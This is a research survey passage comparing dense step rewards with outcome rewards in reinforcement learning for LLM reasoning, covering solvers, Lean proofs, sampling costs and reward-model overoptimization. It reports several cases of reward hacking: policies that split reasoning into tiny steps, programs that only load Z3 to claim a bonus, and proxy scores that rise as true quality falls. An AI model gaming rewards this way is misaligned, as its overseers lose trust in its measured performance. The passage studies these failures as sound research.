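Ali and colleagues trained four models on three benchmarks. ZebraLogic contains house puzzles like the one above, with up to six houses and six attributes. AR-LSAT has analytical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Knights and Knaves puzzles require working out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie.

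The researchers also trained each model with outcome-only rewards, using two prompt styles. The reward was 0.60 for a right answer and 0.15 for readable output. The table compares the better of the two outcome-only runs with SPRING by the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | ZebraLogic | AR-LSAT | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 → 54.0 | 35.7 → 47.0 | 73.6 → 85.3 |
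| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 → 73.7 | 66.5 → 72.2 | 76.6 → 88.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 → 55.7 | 29.1 → 34.3 | 81.4 → 89.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 → 77.9 | 67.3 → 73.9 | 77.1 → 93.1 |

SPRING did better in all 12 comparisons, by 5 to 16 percentage points. Its scores are averages of three runs, which varied by about one point. The evidence is weakest for AR-LSAT, whose test set has only 230 questions, so a five-point gap is about a dozen questions.

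These gains didn't extend to the largest puzzles. After SPRING training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 91.5% of the small ZebraLogic puzzles but only 20.4% of the extra-large ones. It solved one in 60 of the puzzles with six houses and five or six attributes. It also made fewer novel deductions on the extra-large puzzles (2.1 on average) than on the large ones (4.9), and a novelty reward has little to reinforce when such deductions are rare.

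Some failures had little to do with logic. Among the wrong answers, 40 were missing or unusable and 35 had the wrong column headings.

### A sound reward for the wrong thing

The researchers also trained each model without the novelty reward. For Qwen3-1.7B on ZebraLogic, the result was worse than training on outcomes alone.

| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Puzzles fully solved | Individual cells correct |
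|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, best run | 38.6% | 49.9% |
| SPRING without novelty | 19.3% | 59.6% |
| Full SPRING | 54.0% | 59.9% |

Without the novelty reward, the model filled in almost as many cells correctly as with full SPRING but completed far fewer puzzles. It also got more cells right than the outcome-only model but solved half as many puzzles, so accuracy on parts of an answer can be a poor guide to whether the whole answer is correct.

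Z3's verdicts were no less accurate in this version, but the reward instead credited agreement between the reasoning and the final answer, and the absence of contradictions. The agreement test uses the general rules of the puzzle but leaves out the clues, so a wrong answer can pass if the reasoning supports it. In a group without any right answers, GRPO could then reinforce consistent reasoning that doesn't lead to the right answer. A step reward based on accurate checks can therefore do worse than a sparse outcome reward if it rewards the wrong properties.

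That explanation doesn't fit every result. Without the novelty reward, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's failed answers contained more contradictions than with full SPRING (6.8 per 100 steps compared with 0.5), even though the reward still penalized contradictions. Removing the contradiction penalty as well raised the model's accuracy from 61.4% to 66.1%. Ali and colleagues suggest that a penalty offers too little guidance when nothing rewards useful steps.

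Removing novelty lowered the ZebraLogic score of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, by almost 35 points, and those of the other three models by between 2 and 12. Across all models and benchmarks, SPRING without novelty beat the best outcome-only run in seven comparisons and lost in five. Novelty clearly helped, but the smallest model's drop is an extreme case.

### Checking whether the model read the problem correctly

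Z3 checks the model's deductions against the model's own translation of the clues. If the translation is wrong, the solver can accept every step towards a wrong answer.

Suppose the model misreads the first clue in the three-house puzzle and puts Alice immediately to the *right* of the cat owner. The puzzle still has exactly one solution:

| House | Person | Pet | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carol | Fish | Juice |
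| 2 | Bob | Cat | Tea |
| 3 | Alice | Dog | Coffee |

The translation passes SPRING's test for a unique solution, and deductions that lead to this arrangement can earn full process credit. Only the final-answer check detects the mistake, which limits the reward to 0.60. Z3 makes no error, but the model still receives credit for solving a different problem.

In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) added a direct check on the translation. They used SAT-Bench, a set of puzzles that ask whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, to train models to write programs for Z3 and similar tools. A generator builds each puzzle from a logical formula, so the correct formula is known. Z3 then searches for a case in which the model's formula and the correct one disagree. If none exists, the two are equivalent and the model earns 1 point.

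The model gets another point for the right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer. It can also get 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.1 for a program that runs and uses the required solver.

Each SAT-Bench question has only two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time and a right answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning. The penalty makes guessing slightly worse than abstaining on average, but a lucky guess still earns a full point. With the equivalence check, a lucky guess earns about 1 point, while a correct answer with a correct translation earns about 2.

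The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

| Training | Right answers | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAT-RL | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Without the equivalence reward | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| Without supervised fine-tuning first | 54.9% | 48.1% |

The equivalence reward raised accuracy by 6 points and the share of correct translations by 13. Without it, the model sometimes wrote programs that only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which earned a 0.1 bonus for using a solver. The stricter reward reduced the incentive to pursue that bonus alone.

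Initial supervised fine-tuning on worked examples mattered even more than the equivalence reward. Without this step, the model did little better than guessing after reinforcement learning with the same reward. The initial training taught it to write solver programs that run, and the reward could then improve how well those programs matched the puzzles.

Another baseline used the simpler reward from an earlier method, ReTool, and reached 83.5%. That reward covered formatting, right answers and programs that ran. The setup lacked both the equivalence check and SAT-RL's incentive to use symbolic solvers, so the check accounts for only part of the 14-point gap between this baseline and SAT-RL.

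The full method also helped on puzzles outside its training set. On Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of puzzle, the same model's score rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, compared with 47.9% after ReTool training.

### What a yes-or-no solver reward can teach

A plain outcome reward can also teach logical reasoning if the training problems are easy enough for the model to solve some of them. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to assign true or false to variables so that a formula was true. A solver library checked each answer, which earned 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Correct formatting could earn two further rewards of 0.05 each.

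The model could barely do this task at first, but training improved its accuracy and led it to write longer chains of reasoning. It trained on formulas with three to eight variables and also improved on larger formulas from a test set that went up to 16 variables.

Small formulas make a yes-or-no reward less sparse. A formula with three variables has only eight possible assignments, so a random guess solves any solvable formula of that size at least one time in eight, and eight random guesses all fail at most 34% of the time. If a formula has eight variables and only one solution, eight random guesses all fail 97% of the time. Training on a mixture of sizes can therefore give a weak model some early successes before it learns to solve harder problems.

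The skill did not transfer well to other ways of writing the same problem, even though an exact checker rewards the right assignment in any format. After training on formulas in mathematical notation, the model barely improved on equivalent problems in a standard machine-readable format or in a story about friends and cookies. Training directly on the stories also worked less well than training on the formulas, which Zhao and colleagues attribute largely to the model's weak starting point.

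Zhao and colleagues propose denser rewards for future work, such as the share of clauses (the separate conditions in a formula) that an assignment satisfies. This score would rarely be zero, but it might not measure progress well, because a model could score high without reasoning. If each clause has three alternatives, each involving a different variable, a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average.

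### Scores for each tactic in a Lean proof

The proof checker Lean makes it possible to give credit to specific parts of an answer. A Lean proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands that each change what remains to be proved. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean's record of which tactics failed to assign rewards in three steps:

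1. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1.
2. If Lean rejects the proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05.
3. The first faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.10, even if Lean reports no separate error for the later ones.

The last rule, first-error propagation, treats every tactic after the first error as invalid, because the model wrote those tactics to continue a faulty proof.

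The researchers then subtract the group's share of accepted proofs from each tactic's score and add the result to GRPO's usual advantage. They do this only at the first token of each tactic, which normally names the command and so determines the next move in the proof.

Suppose the model writes four proofs and Lean accepts one. GRPO's ordinary advantage is +1.73 for the accepted proof and −0.58 for each rejected one. If a rejected proof has five tactics and the first error is in the third, its tokens get these advantages:

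| Tokens in the rejected proof | Advantage |
|---|---|
| First token of tactics 1 and 2 | $-0.58 - 0.05 - 0.25 = -0.88$ |
| First token of tactics 3 to 5 | $-0.58 - 0.10 - 0.25 = -0.93$ |
| All other tokens | $-0.58$ |

The difference between a sound tactic and a faulty one is only 0.05. The first tokens of the sound tactics also get a larger penalty than under ordinary GRPO. In the accepted proof, the first token of each tactic rises to +2.48. Most of the added signal therefore increases the reward or penalty for the whole proof at the points where the model chooses a tactic.

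The method makes more difference when Lean rejects all four proofs. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from that group, but this method assigns −0.05 to the first token of each tactic before the error and −0.10 to the first token of each tactic from the error onwards. Training then discourages all the attempted tactics, but the sound ones less strongly.

Kim and Yun interpret the scores as an approximation of potential-based shaping, though they don't claim that its guarantee holds. The same opening tactic can score 1 in an accepted proof and −0.05 in a rejected one, so the score depends on more than the state of the proof.

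### The direct comparison with outcome-only training

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers and compared the combined reward with ordinary GRPO. They tested the provers on MiniF2F (competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). The table shows the percentage of theorems each prover solved within 32 attempts.

| Prover and benchmark | Before RL | Outcome only | Outcome and tactics |
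|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 |

Adding tactic rewards raised scores by about 1 point over outcome-only training in each case. With 64 attempts, the gains were 1.3 and 0.4 points on MiniF2F, and 0.0 and 0.9 on ProofNet. Provers trained with the combined reward scored between 0.6 and 2.5 points higher on MiniF2F than they did before reinforcement learning.

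These differences are small. MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems, so 1.4 points is three or four problems, and the reported standard deviations are as high as 1 point. The differences are consistently in the same direction, which is modest evidence of a benefit, but no single comparison is convincing.

Whether locating the error produced the benefit is even less certain. In another test, the researchers gave every tactic in a rejected proof the same score of −0.10, which removed all information about where the proof went wrong. STP-Lean still solved 57.7% of MiniF2F within 32 attempts and 58.7% within 64, compared with 55.7% and 57.9% for ordinary GRPO. On that benchmark, extra weight on the first token of each tactic might explain most of the gain.

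On ProofNet, separate penalties scored about 1 point higher than equal ones in each case. First-error propagation also appeared to help, since removing it lowered every score by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Giving the tactic score to all tokens instead of just the first lowered the results by similar amounts. All these differences are small enough that chance could account for much of them.

Tactic scores alone didn't work as well as tactic scores combined with outcome rewards. STP-Lean solved 56.8% of MiniF2F within 64 attempts with tactic scores alone and 59.2% with both. Kim and Yun suggest that outcome rewards supply an overall goal that tactic scores lack. They didn't test a learned process reward model, because no large collection of step-by-step labels existed for Lean.

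One of their failed proofs shows what Lean's check leaves out. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for every function on the integers that satisfies

$$f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b))$$

The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation and then called a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which can't handle an unknown function this way. Lean reported an error only at that last call. The nine substitutions were correct, so they got the milder penalty, even though they hadn't advanced the proof.

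### Finer rewards for proofs that already work

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) gained less from detailed Lean rewards in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*. They trained provers to write a proof, read Lean's error messages and revise the proof if necessary. The main reward depended only on whether the proof passed, apart from a small amount for formatting. They then tried adding three other rewards, one at a time, based on the number of tactics, how much work each kind of tactic automates, and how many open goals the tactics closed.

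The table gives success on MiniF2F within 32 attempts, starting from a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover.

| Reward | Theorems proved | Difference from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.1% | |
| Pass or fail | 68.4% | |
| With number of tactics | 69.2% | +2 problems |
| With level of automation | 68.0% | −1 problem |
| With goals closed | 67.2% | −3 problems |

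The differences in the table are too small to justify preferring any of the additions. The results also provide little evidence about partial credit, because the researchers gave the bonuses only when a proof passed. A failed proof that closed three of four goals received no more reward than one that closed none. The additions could therefore rank successful proofs by style, but they couldn't help the model produce its first successful proof.

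The bonus for the number of tactics is also hard to interpret. The researchers describe shorter proofs as better, but their formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which favors longer ones.

Ji and colleagues kept only theorems that the starting model proved in between one eighth and one half of its attempts, so successes were already common in this training set. During training they sampled 24 proofs per theorem. Even at a success rate of one eighth, all 24 would fail only about 4% of the time, so detailed rewards could do little to reduce sparsity.

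Lean's error messages were more useful as text for the model to read. With the same pass-or-fail reward, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 65.5%, while training with error messages and a chance to revise reached 68.4%. The benefit came mostly from revision. When only the first proof in each attempt was counted, the revising model solved 64.7%, slightly less than the model without error messages.

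### Why puzzles gained more than proofs

SPRING beat outcome-only training by 5 to 16 points on puzzles, while tactic rewards in Lean beat it by only about 1 point. Model size explains little of the difference, because the Lean provers had 7 billion parameters and the similarly sized Qwen3-8B still gained 7 points on ZebraLogic and 16 on Knights and Knaves.

The strength of the starting models matters more. Outcome-only training raised Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 70.9% on ZebraLogic with the same prompt, so the model still had much to learn from reinforcement learning of any kind. The Lean provers had already trained heavily on proofs. Outcome-only training barely changed STP-Lean's results within 32 attempts on MiniF2F, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's 75.6%. Ji and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already brought out most of what that model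 could do, and that most of the remaining problems were too easy or too hard to provide a signal.

Kim and Yun also used a fairly light training setup, with four proofs per theorem and updates to only a small set of added parameters. A larger run might make it easier for one reward to outperform another.

The model's existing success rate is a less complete explanation. Partial credit should help most when right answers are rare, and Qwen3-1.7B did gain the most on ZebraLogic, where outcome-only training left it with the lowest score. But Qwen3-8B gained the most on Knights and Knaves, where it solved about half the puzzles before training. At that rate, many groups should contain both right and wrong answers. SPRING may have helped there by distinguishing correct answers reached through sound reasoning from lucky guesses, which are possible because a puzzle with two characters has only four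 possible answers.

The two fields also measure success differently. SPRING's scores come from one answer per puzzle, while the Lean results count a theorem as solved if any of 32 or 64 attempts succeeds. Suppose training raises a prover's success rate on a theorem from 20% to 40% per attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts was already 99.9%, so its benchmark score would barely change. Comparing success rates for single attempts would be fairer.

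SPRING's training and test puzzles also came from the same benchmarks, whereas Kim and Yun trained on a separate collection of theorems and tested on MiniF2F and ProofNet. The weak transfer between formats in SATQuest suggests that this difference could matter considerably.

Finally, a useful step is easier to define in a puzzle than in a proof. Each novel deduction about the three houses rules out some of a fixed number of arrangements, so it brings the model closer to the solution. With a theorem about all integers, a model can make any number of novel deductions without getting closer to a proof. In the failed olympiad proof, seven of the nine substitutions would count as novel under SPRING's definition, since only the other two follow from earlier ones, and the model could have kept substituting new numbers forever.

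## Experiments on when denser rewards repay their cost

Z3 and Lean can check a step without generating any text. But most mathematics problems come with only a final answer, so trainers who want step scores have to estimate them, often by sampling many continuations of each partial solution. They could instead use the same compute to sample more complete answers and run more training updates.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured this trade-off in 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They preregistered each study, fixing its hypotheses and main comparisons before the runs. The models trained on competition problems with numeric answers from the MATH dataset. Accuracy is the share of correct answers over eight attempts at each of 200 unseen problems.

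### Why sampled step scores use so many tokens

The Monte-Carlo reward estimates how the chance of success changes as an answer proceeds. In the main version, the trainer cuts each answer into six segments at five fixed points, and the policy writes four new endings from each cut. If three of the four endings from the start of a segment are correct, but only one of the four from its end is, the segment's credit is $1/4 - 3/4 = -0.5$. The trainer adds this credit to the usual GRPO advantage of every token in the segment.

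Suppose a 600-token answer is cut every 100 tokens, with four new endings generated from each cut, and each ending also stops at token 600. One ending from each cut takes $500 + 400 + 300 + 200 + 100 = 1{,}500$ tokens, so four from each take 6,000. The endings make up 6,000 of the 6,600 tokens, or 91%, the same share that Singh and colleagues measured.

The policy never trains on these endings, which are used only to score the original answer. With a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B received 584 updates with outcome rewards but only 50 with the Monte-Carlo reward.

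### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

The Monte-Carlo reward led outcome rewards by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but trailed them by 14.3 points after the same number of tokens. The table shows a repeat of the experiment with 12 new random seeds, including versions that use less compute because they sample fewer endings.

| Endings per cut | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
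|---|---|---|---|
| Four | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because a GPU can generate endings in large batches, which takes less time per token than training. An update with four endings per cut was about 1.6 times as efficient as an ordinary one, according to a gradient-based estimate, but it would have had to be about 11 times as efficient to make up for the extra tokens it used.

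Part of the 14-point gap comes from the 380-token limit on answers, which truncated 73% of the model's initial answers. Every run therefore had to learn to finish within the limit, and the outcome-only runs had far more updates in which to learn this. At the end of training in the repeat, the limit still truncated 22% of answers from outcome-only training, compared with 67% from training with four endings per cut.

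With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. When Singh and colleagues also gave the Monte-Carlo reward as much training time as the outcome reward, it trailed by 3.3 points with four endings per cut and by 1.1 with one ending, a gap that could be due to chance. So in these experiments sampled step scores weren't worth the extra computation, but the deficit depended heavily on the setup.

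A learned critic predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal state, so it does not need the endings. At equal tokens, one version of the critic finished 0.4 points behind outcome rewards and another finished 0.7 points ahead. But fitting the critic took extra time, and at equal training time both versions were about a point behind.

### Choosing problems near a one-half success rate

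Trainers can also use compute to choose better problems. For each update, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate prompts and predicted the policy's success on each one with a single pass through the model, without generating text. They then trained the policy on the six prompts with predictions closest to one half, plus two random ones.

With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same mix of problems.

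The usual argument for targeting a success rate of one half is that uniform groups are rarest there. Prompt selection reduced the share of uniform groups by 8 to 19 percentage points, but accuracy rose in only some of those settings. The gains appeared mainly where the policy was likely to fail on more than half of the candidates, so choosing prompts near one half meant choosing easier ones. With a target of 25% instead, the gain disappeared on both models. Five of the six preregistered predictions about where selection would help were correct, though four of those five were predictions of no gain.

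Prompt selection mostly made training faster. It reached the final accuracy of ordinary training with about 78% of the tokens, but its lead on Qwen3-0.6B shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when both runs continued for twice as long. Doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO brought it within half a point of prompt selection. Some published gains of one or two points from denser rewards might therefore disappear against a better-tuned baseline.

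Dynamic sampling, an alternative, generates whole groups of answers and discards those in which every answer receives the same reward. It lost 1.8 points at an equal token budget because the discarded answers still counted toward that budget.

### What the comparison leaves open

Most of the computation for the Monte-Carlo reward goes to sampling, which a compiler or solver doesn't need. Solver feedback can require extra text, since SPRING's policy has to write each step both in English and as a formula, but this adds far less text than 20 new endings per answer. The learned critic's results show that step scores that take little compute don't guarantee a gain. However, the critic's predictions were rough, and an exact checker, which Singh and colleagues didn't test, might do better.

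The models also succeeded fairly often. After only 50 updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about a quarter of the test problems. These results therefore provide little evidence about tasks on which the policy almost never succeeds. The answers were short too, so fewer steps shared the same advantage than in a proof or a long solution.

### When no answer succeeds

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a run on a task far beyond the base model's ability. An exact checker scored every answer zero for 156 steps, so the rewards within each group were identical.

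A Monte-Carlo reward doesn't help when every sampled completion fails, because all the estimates are zero and so are the differences between them. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, demonstrated this on a graph puzzle. Ten branches, each ten nodes long, lead out from a central node. The model reads a list of connections and must write the path from the center to a given endpoint.

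Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a right answer. The researchers trained it in four ways:

- ordinary outcome rewards
- VinePPO, which estimates step values from the policy's own continuations
- progress rewards, which estimate them from another model's continuations
- best-of-N training, which aims for at least one success in several attempts

All four methods finished with a success rate of zero. On a small graph with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training, all four learned the task. VinePPO learned it in fewer updates than training with ordinary outcome rewards did.

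Nonzero step scores weren't enough either. Prakash and Buvanesh tried progress rewards with helper models that solved the hard puzzle 65% and 85% of the time. About half or more of the steps then received a nonzero score, but the policy still learned nothing and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They suspect that the helpers were too different from the policy. A weaker policy may not benefit from reaching a partial path that only a strong helper can complete.

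None of the four methods used a program to check intermediate steps, although a program could easily check each connection in a path. Such a reward would seldom be zero, but it could fail to favor the correct branch, because every connection on the nine wrong branches is also real.

The model did learn the hard puzzle from ordinary outcome rewards alone when easier puzzles, graphs with five branches of five nodes, made up half of the training data. This is a simple form of curriculum, in which easier tasks prepare a model for harder ones.

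The easier puzzles helped only if the model learned the right skill from them. When they had two branches of five nodes, the model often learned to explore only two branches before answering. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Mixing in either size alone did not help with the hard puzzle, but mixing in all the sizes did, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which size is useful.

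The study covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the researchers had to write their own versions of some of the methods. They also chose not to use supervised fine-tuning, which developers often use to help a model get its first successes.

### Partial credit for very unlikely answers

Partial credit that doesn't depend on final success can overcome this barrier. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) trained models to produce a particular movie quote. The table shows how often each model produced the quote before and after training with a reward for the exact wording.

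| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers then replaced the exact match with a score based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's text into the quote. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose to nearly 50%. But when they had first taught the model the quote through supervised fine-tuning, the edit-distance reward did worse than the exact-match reward. A near miss scores almost as well as the full quote, so fixing the last few words adds little to the reward.

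They ran a similar test on one problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. The pair (0, 0) is in both sets, so the answer is $51 + 67 - 1 = 117$. An outcome reward gives an answer of 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, the same score as a random guess. For the dense reward, a language model judge gave partial credit for reaching any of five key steps in the known solution.

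| Reward | Ordinary model | Model trained to avoid the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Outcome only | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Partial credit | 92.2% | 0.0% |

The large gain in the middle column shows that accurate partial credit can lead a policy to a solution it rarely finds on its own. However, the researchers trained and tested on the same problem, with a judge that had its key steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the model became better at other problems. The starting success rate also doesn't fully explain why the outcome reward failed, since Qwen2-7B started at a similar rate on the movie quote and learned it almost perfectly.

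Clay and colleagues had used supervised training to suppress the right answer in the model shown in the last column. Partial credit raised that model's average reward to about 0.6, but none of its 128 test answers was right. They see this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps.

### Rewarding the correct part of a failed answer

Few training sets list the key steps for every problem, but failed answers often contain usable steps. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the steps before the first error made up 34% of the answer.

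The method uses a process reward model (PRM) only to find the first error. A correct answer gets a reward of 1. In a wrong answer, each token before the error gets 0.5 and the rest get 0. The trainer then subtracts the group's average reward, in which each wrong answer counts as the mean of its token rewards.

Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and the first error comes 40% of the way through each one. Tokens before the error earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0, so the average reward per token is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. Tokens before the error therefore get an advantage of +0.3, and the others get −0.2. An outcome reward would give every token an advantage of zero.

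The first version led to reward hacking. The policy split its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by leaving the last part of the correct prefix unrewarded, and accuracy improved. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
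| Outcome plus average PRM score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Outcome plus share of steps before the error | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| Outcome plus credit for the correct prefix | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

The gains over outcome rewards are between 1.4 and 1.9 points. The PRM processes each answer once and samples no endings, so a training step takes about 10% longer. This is a much better improvement for the added training time than the Monte-Carlo reward gives, although Singh and colleagues got gains of this size from a better learning rate. Averaging the PRM's scores over the whole answer gave worse results than using no PRM.

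Liu and colleagues also report that on 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded after restarting from one of its own correct prefixes. The comparison isn't fair, because the model got 32 further attempts from each prefix, and the same number of fresh attempts might have succeeded too.

### Correcting the first error

A better controlled test suggests that a correct prefix often isn't enough. In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model compares its failed answer with a reference solution, finds the first error and replaces that one step. The replacement is usually under 200 tokens, in answers that average nearly 7,000.

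The researchers took 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each and counted how many it solved at least once from different starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The correct prefix | 31 |
| The prefix and the original error | 29 |
| The prefix and a correction made without the reference solution | 47 |
| The prefix and a correction made with the reference solution | 80 |

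Keeping the correct prefix was no better than starting again. The gain came from the correction, which depended heavily on the reference solution. Yang and colleagues report that average success rose from 0.07% with the original error to 1.56% with the correction, but the lower figure is doubtful. With the 32 attempts per problem that they describe, solving 29 of 334 problems implies a rate of at least 0.27%.

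For training, the model first imitates its own correct prefixes followed by the corrections, and then goes through ordinary GRPO. On the training problems, average reward reached 28.8%, compared with 13.5% for reinforcement learning alone. Across four competition benchmarks, the average score was 34.9, compared with 32.0. (The averages in the paper, 33.7 and 28.3, include the training problems and so make the advantage look larger.)

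Imitating the full reference solutions before reinforcement learning lowered the benchmark average to 21.2, below the untrained model's 25.1. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions differ too much from the model's own writing, whereas a short correction leaves most of the model's text unchanged.

### Restarting before the error

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used no reference solutions in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. In their method, SRPO, the policy looks for the first error in one of its failed answers and restarts just before it. Half of the training budget goes to four fresh answers and half to four continuations from the restart point. The continuations share the same beginning, so any difference in their rewards comes from the later tokens, and SRPO applies these rewards only to those tokens.

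On programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster. Both methods used eight scored attempts per prompt, but SRPO also had to generate the failed answer and look for the error. Restarting from a random step was no faster than GRPO, so the choice of restart point mattered.

About half of the restart points the policy chose came after the first error, according to Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers used as a judge. At least one of four continuations succeeded for 28.7% of error-free prefixes and 16.3% of prefixes that contained an error.

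Results outside programming were mixed. After training on 400 olympiad problems, SRPO had the best score of the trained models on most of the ten benchmarks, but not on olympiad problems. On those, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 25.5% with SRPO, 25.0% with GRPO and 26.0% with no training. Some of the largest gains were on science questions, where scores varied by more than 10 points between runs.

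Restarts mainly improve where rewards are placed. Samanta and colleagues found that, at first, continuations from a failed answer succeeded less often than fresh answers, so restarting doesn't solve the problem of a policy that never succeeds.

### When sparsity is the binding limit

If rewards are rare, the simplest remedy is to sample more answers. For each original answer, sampling four endings at each of five cuts uses about as many tokens as sampling ten extra answers, which would expand a group of 8 to 88. The table shows how much the larger group helps.

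| Success rate | Chance of a success in 8 answers | Chance of a success in 88 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.09% |

At a success rate of 25%, sparsity is hardly a problem, and a denser reward is worth adding only if it assigns reward more accurately to the parts of an answer. At 1%, sampling a larger group of answers per problem may be enough. Sparsity becomes the main obstacle at much lower rates, when even the largest practical group is unlikely to include a success and the training data contain no easier problems that teach the same skill.

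Even then, a denser reward must credit something the policy already does at least occasionally. *RLVP* (2026), a study of language-model agents, likewise concludes that a dense reward's benefit depends on reachability and a bounded optimizer, and isn't intrinsic to the signal. The credit also can't come from the policy's own final successes, which rules out the Monte-Carlo reward. Solver checks, key steps from a reference solution and progressive point matching all meet this condition, but the steps they reward must still lead towards a full solution.

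Testing a model with too few attempts can make rewards look sparser than they are. A policy with a 2% success rate on a problem has about an 8% chance of failing 128 times in a row. In the InT experiment, the model had failed each of the 334 problems 128 times, but solved 40 of them in fresh, unaided attempts.

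## Experiments that train models against rewards known to be flawed

Researchers can't tell from training logs alone whether a verifier accepts wrong answers, so those who study flawed rewards score each answer twice. The policy trains only on the first score, a proxy reward with known faults. The second score comes from a more trusted check. If the proxy score rises while the trusted score stalls or falls, the fault has affected what the model learned.

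### True reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

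They then optimized a policy against each proxy using reinforcement learning with PPO and, separately, best-of-$n$ sampling, which samples $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let $d$ be the distance between the optimized policy and the starting one, measured as the square root of their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The gold score followed

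$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimization eats into it. In these formulas, best-of-$n$ sampling loses its whole gain at twice the distance of the peak, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

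Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy, like the one in InstructGPT, had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

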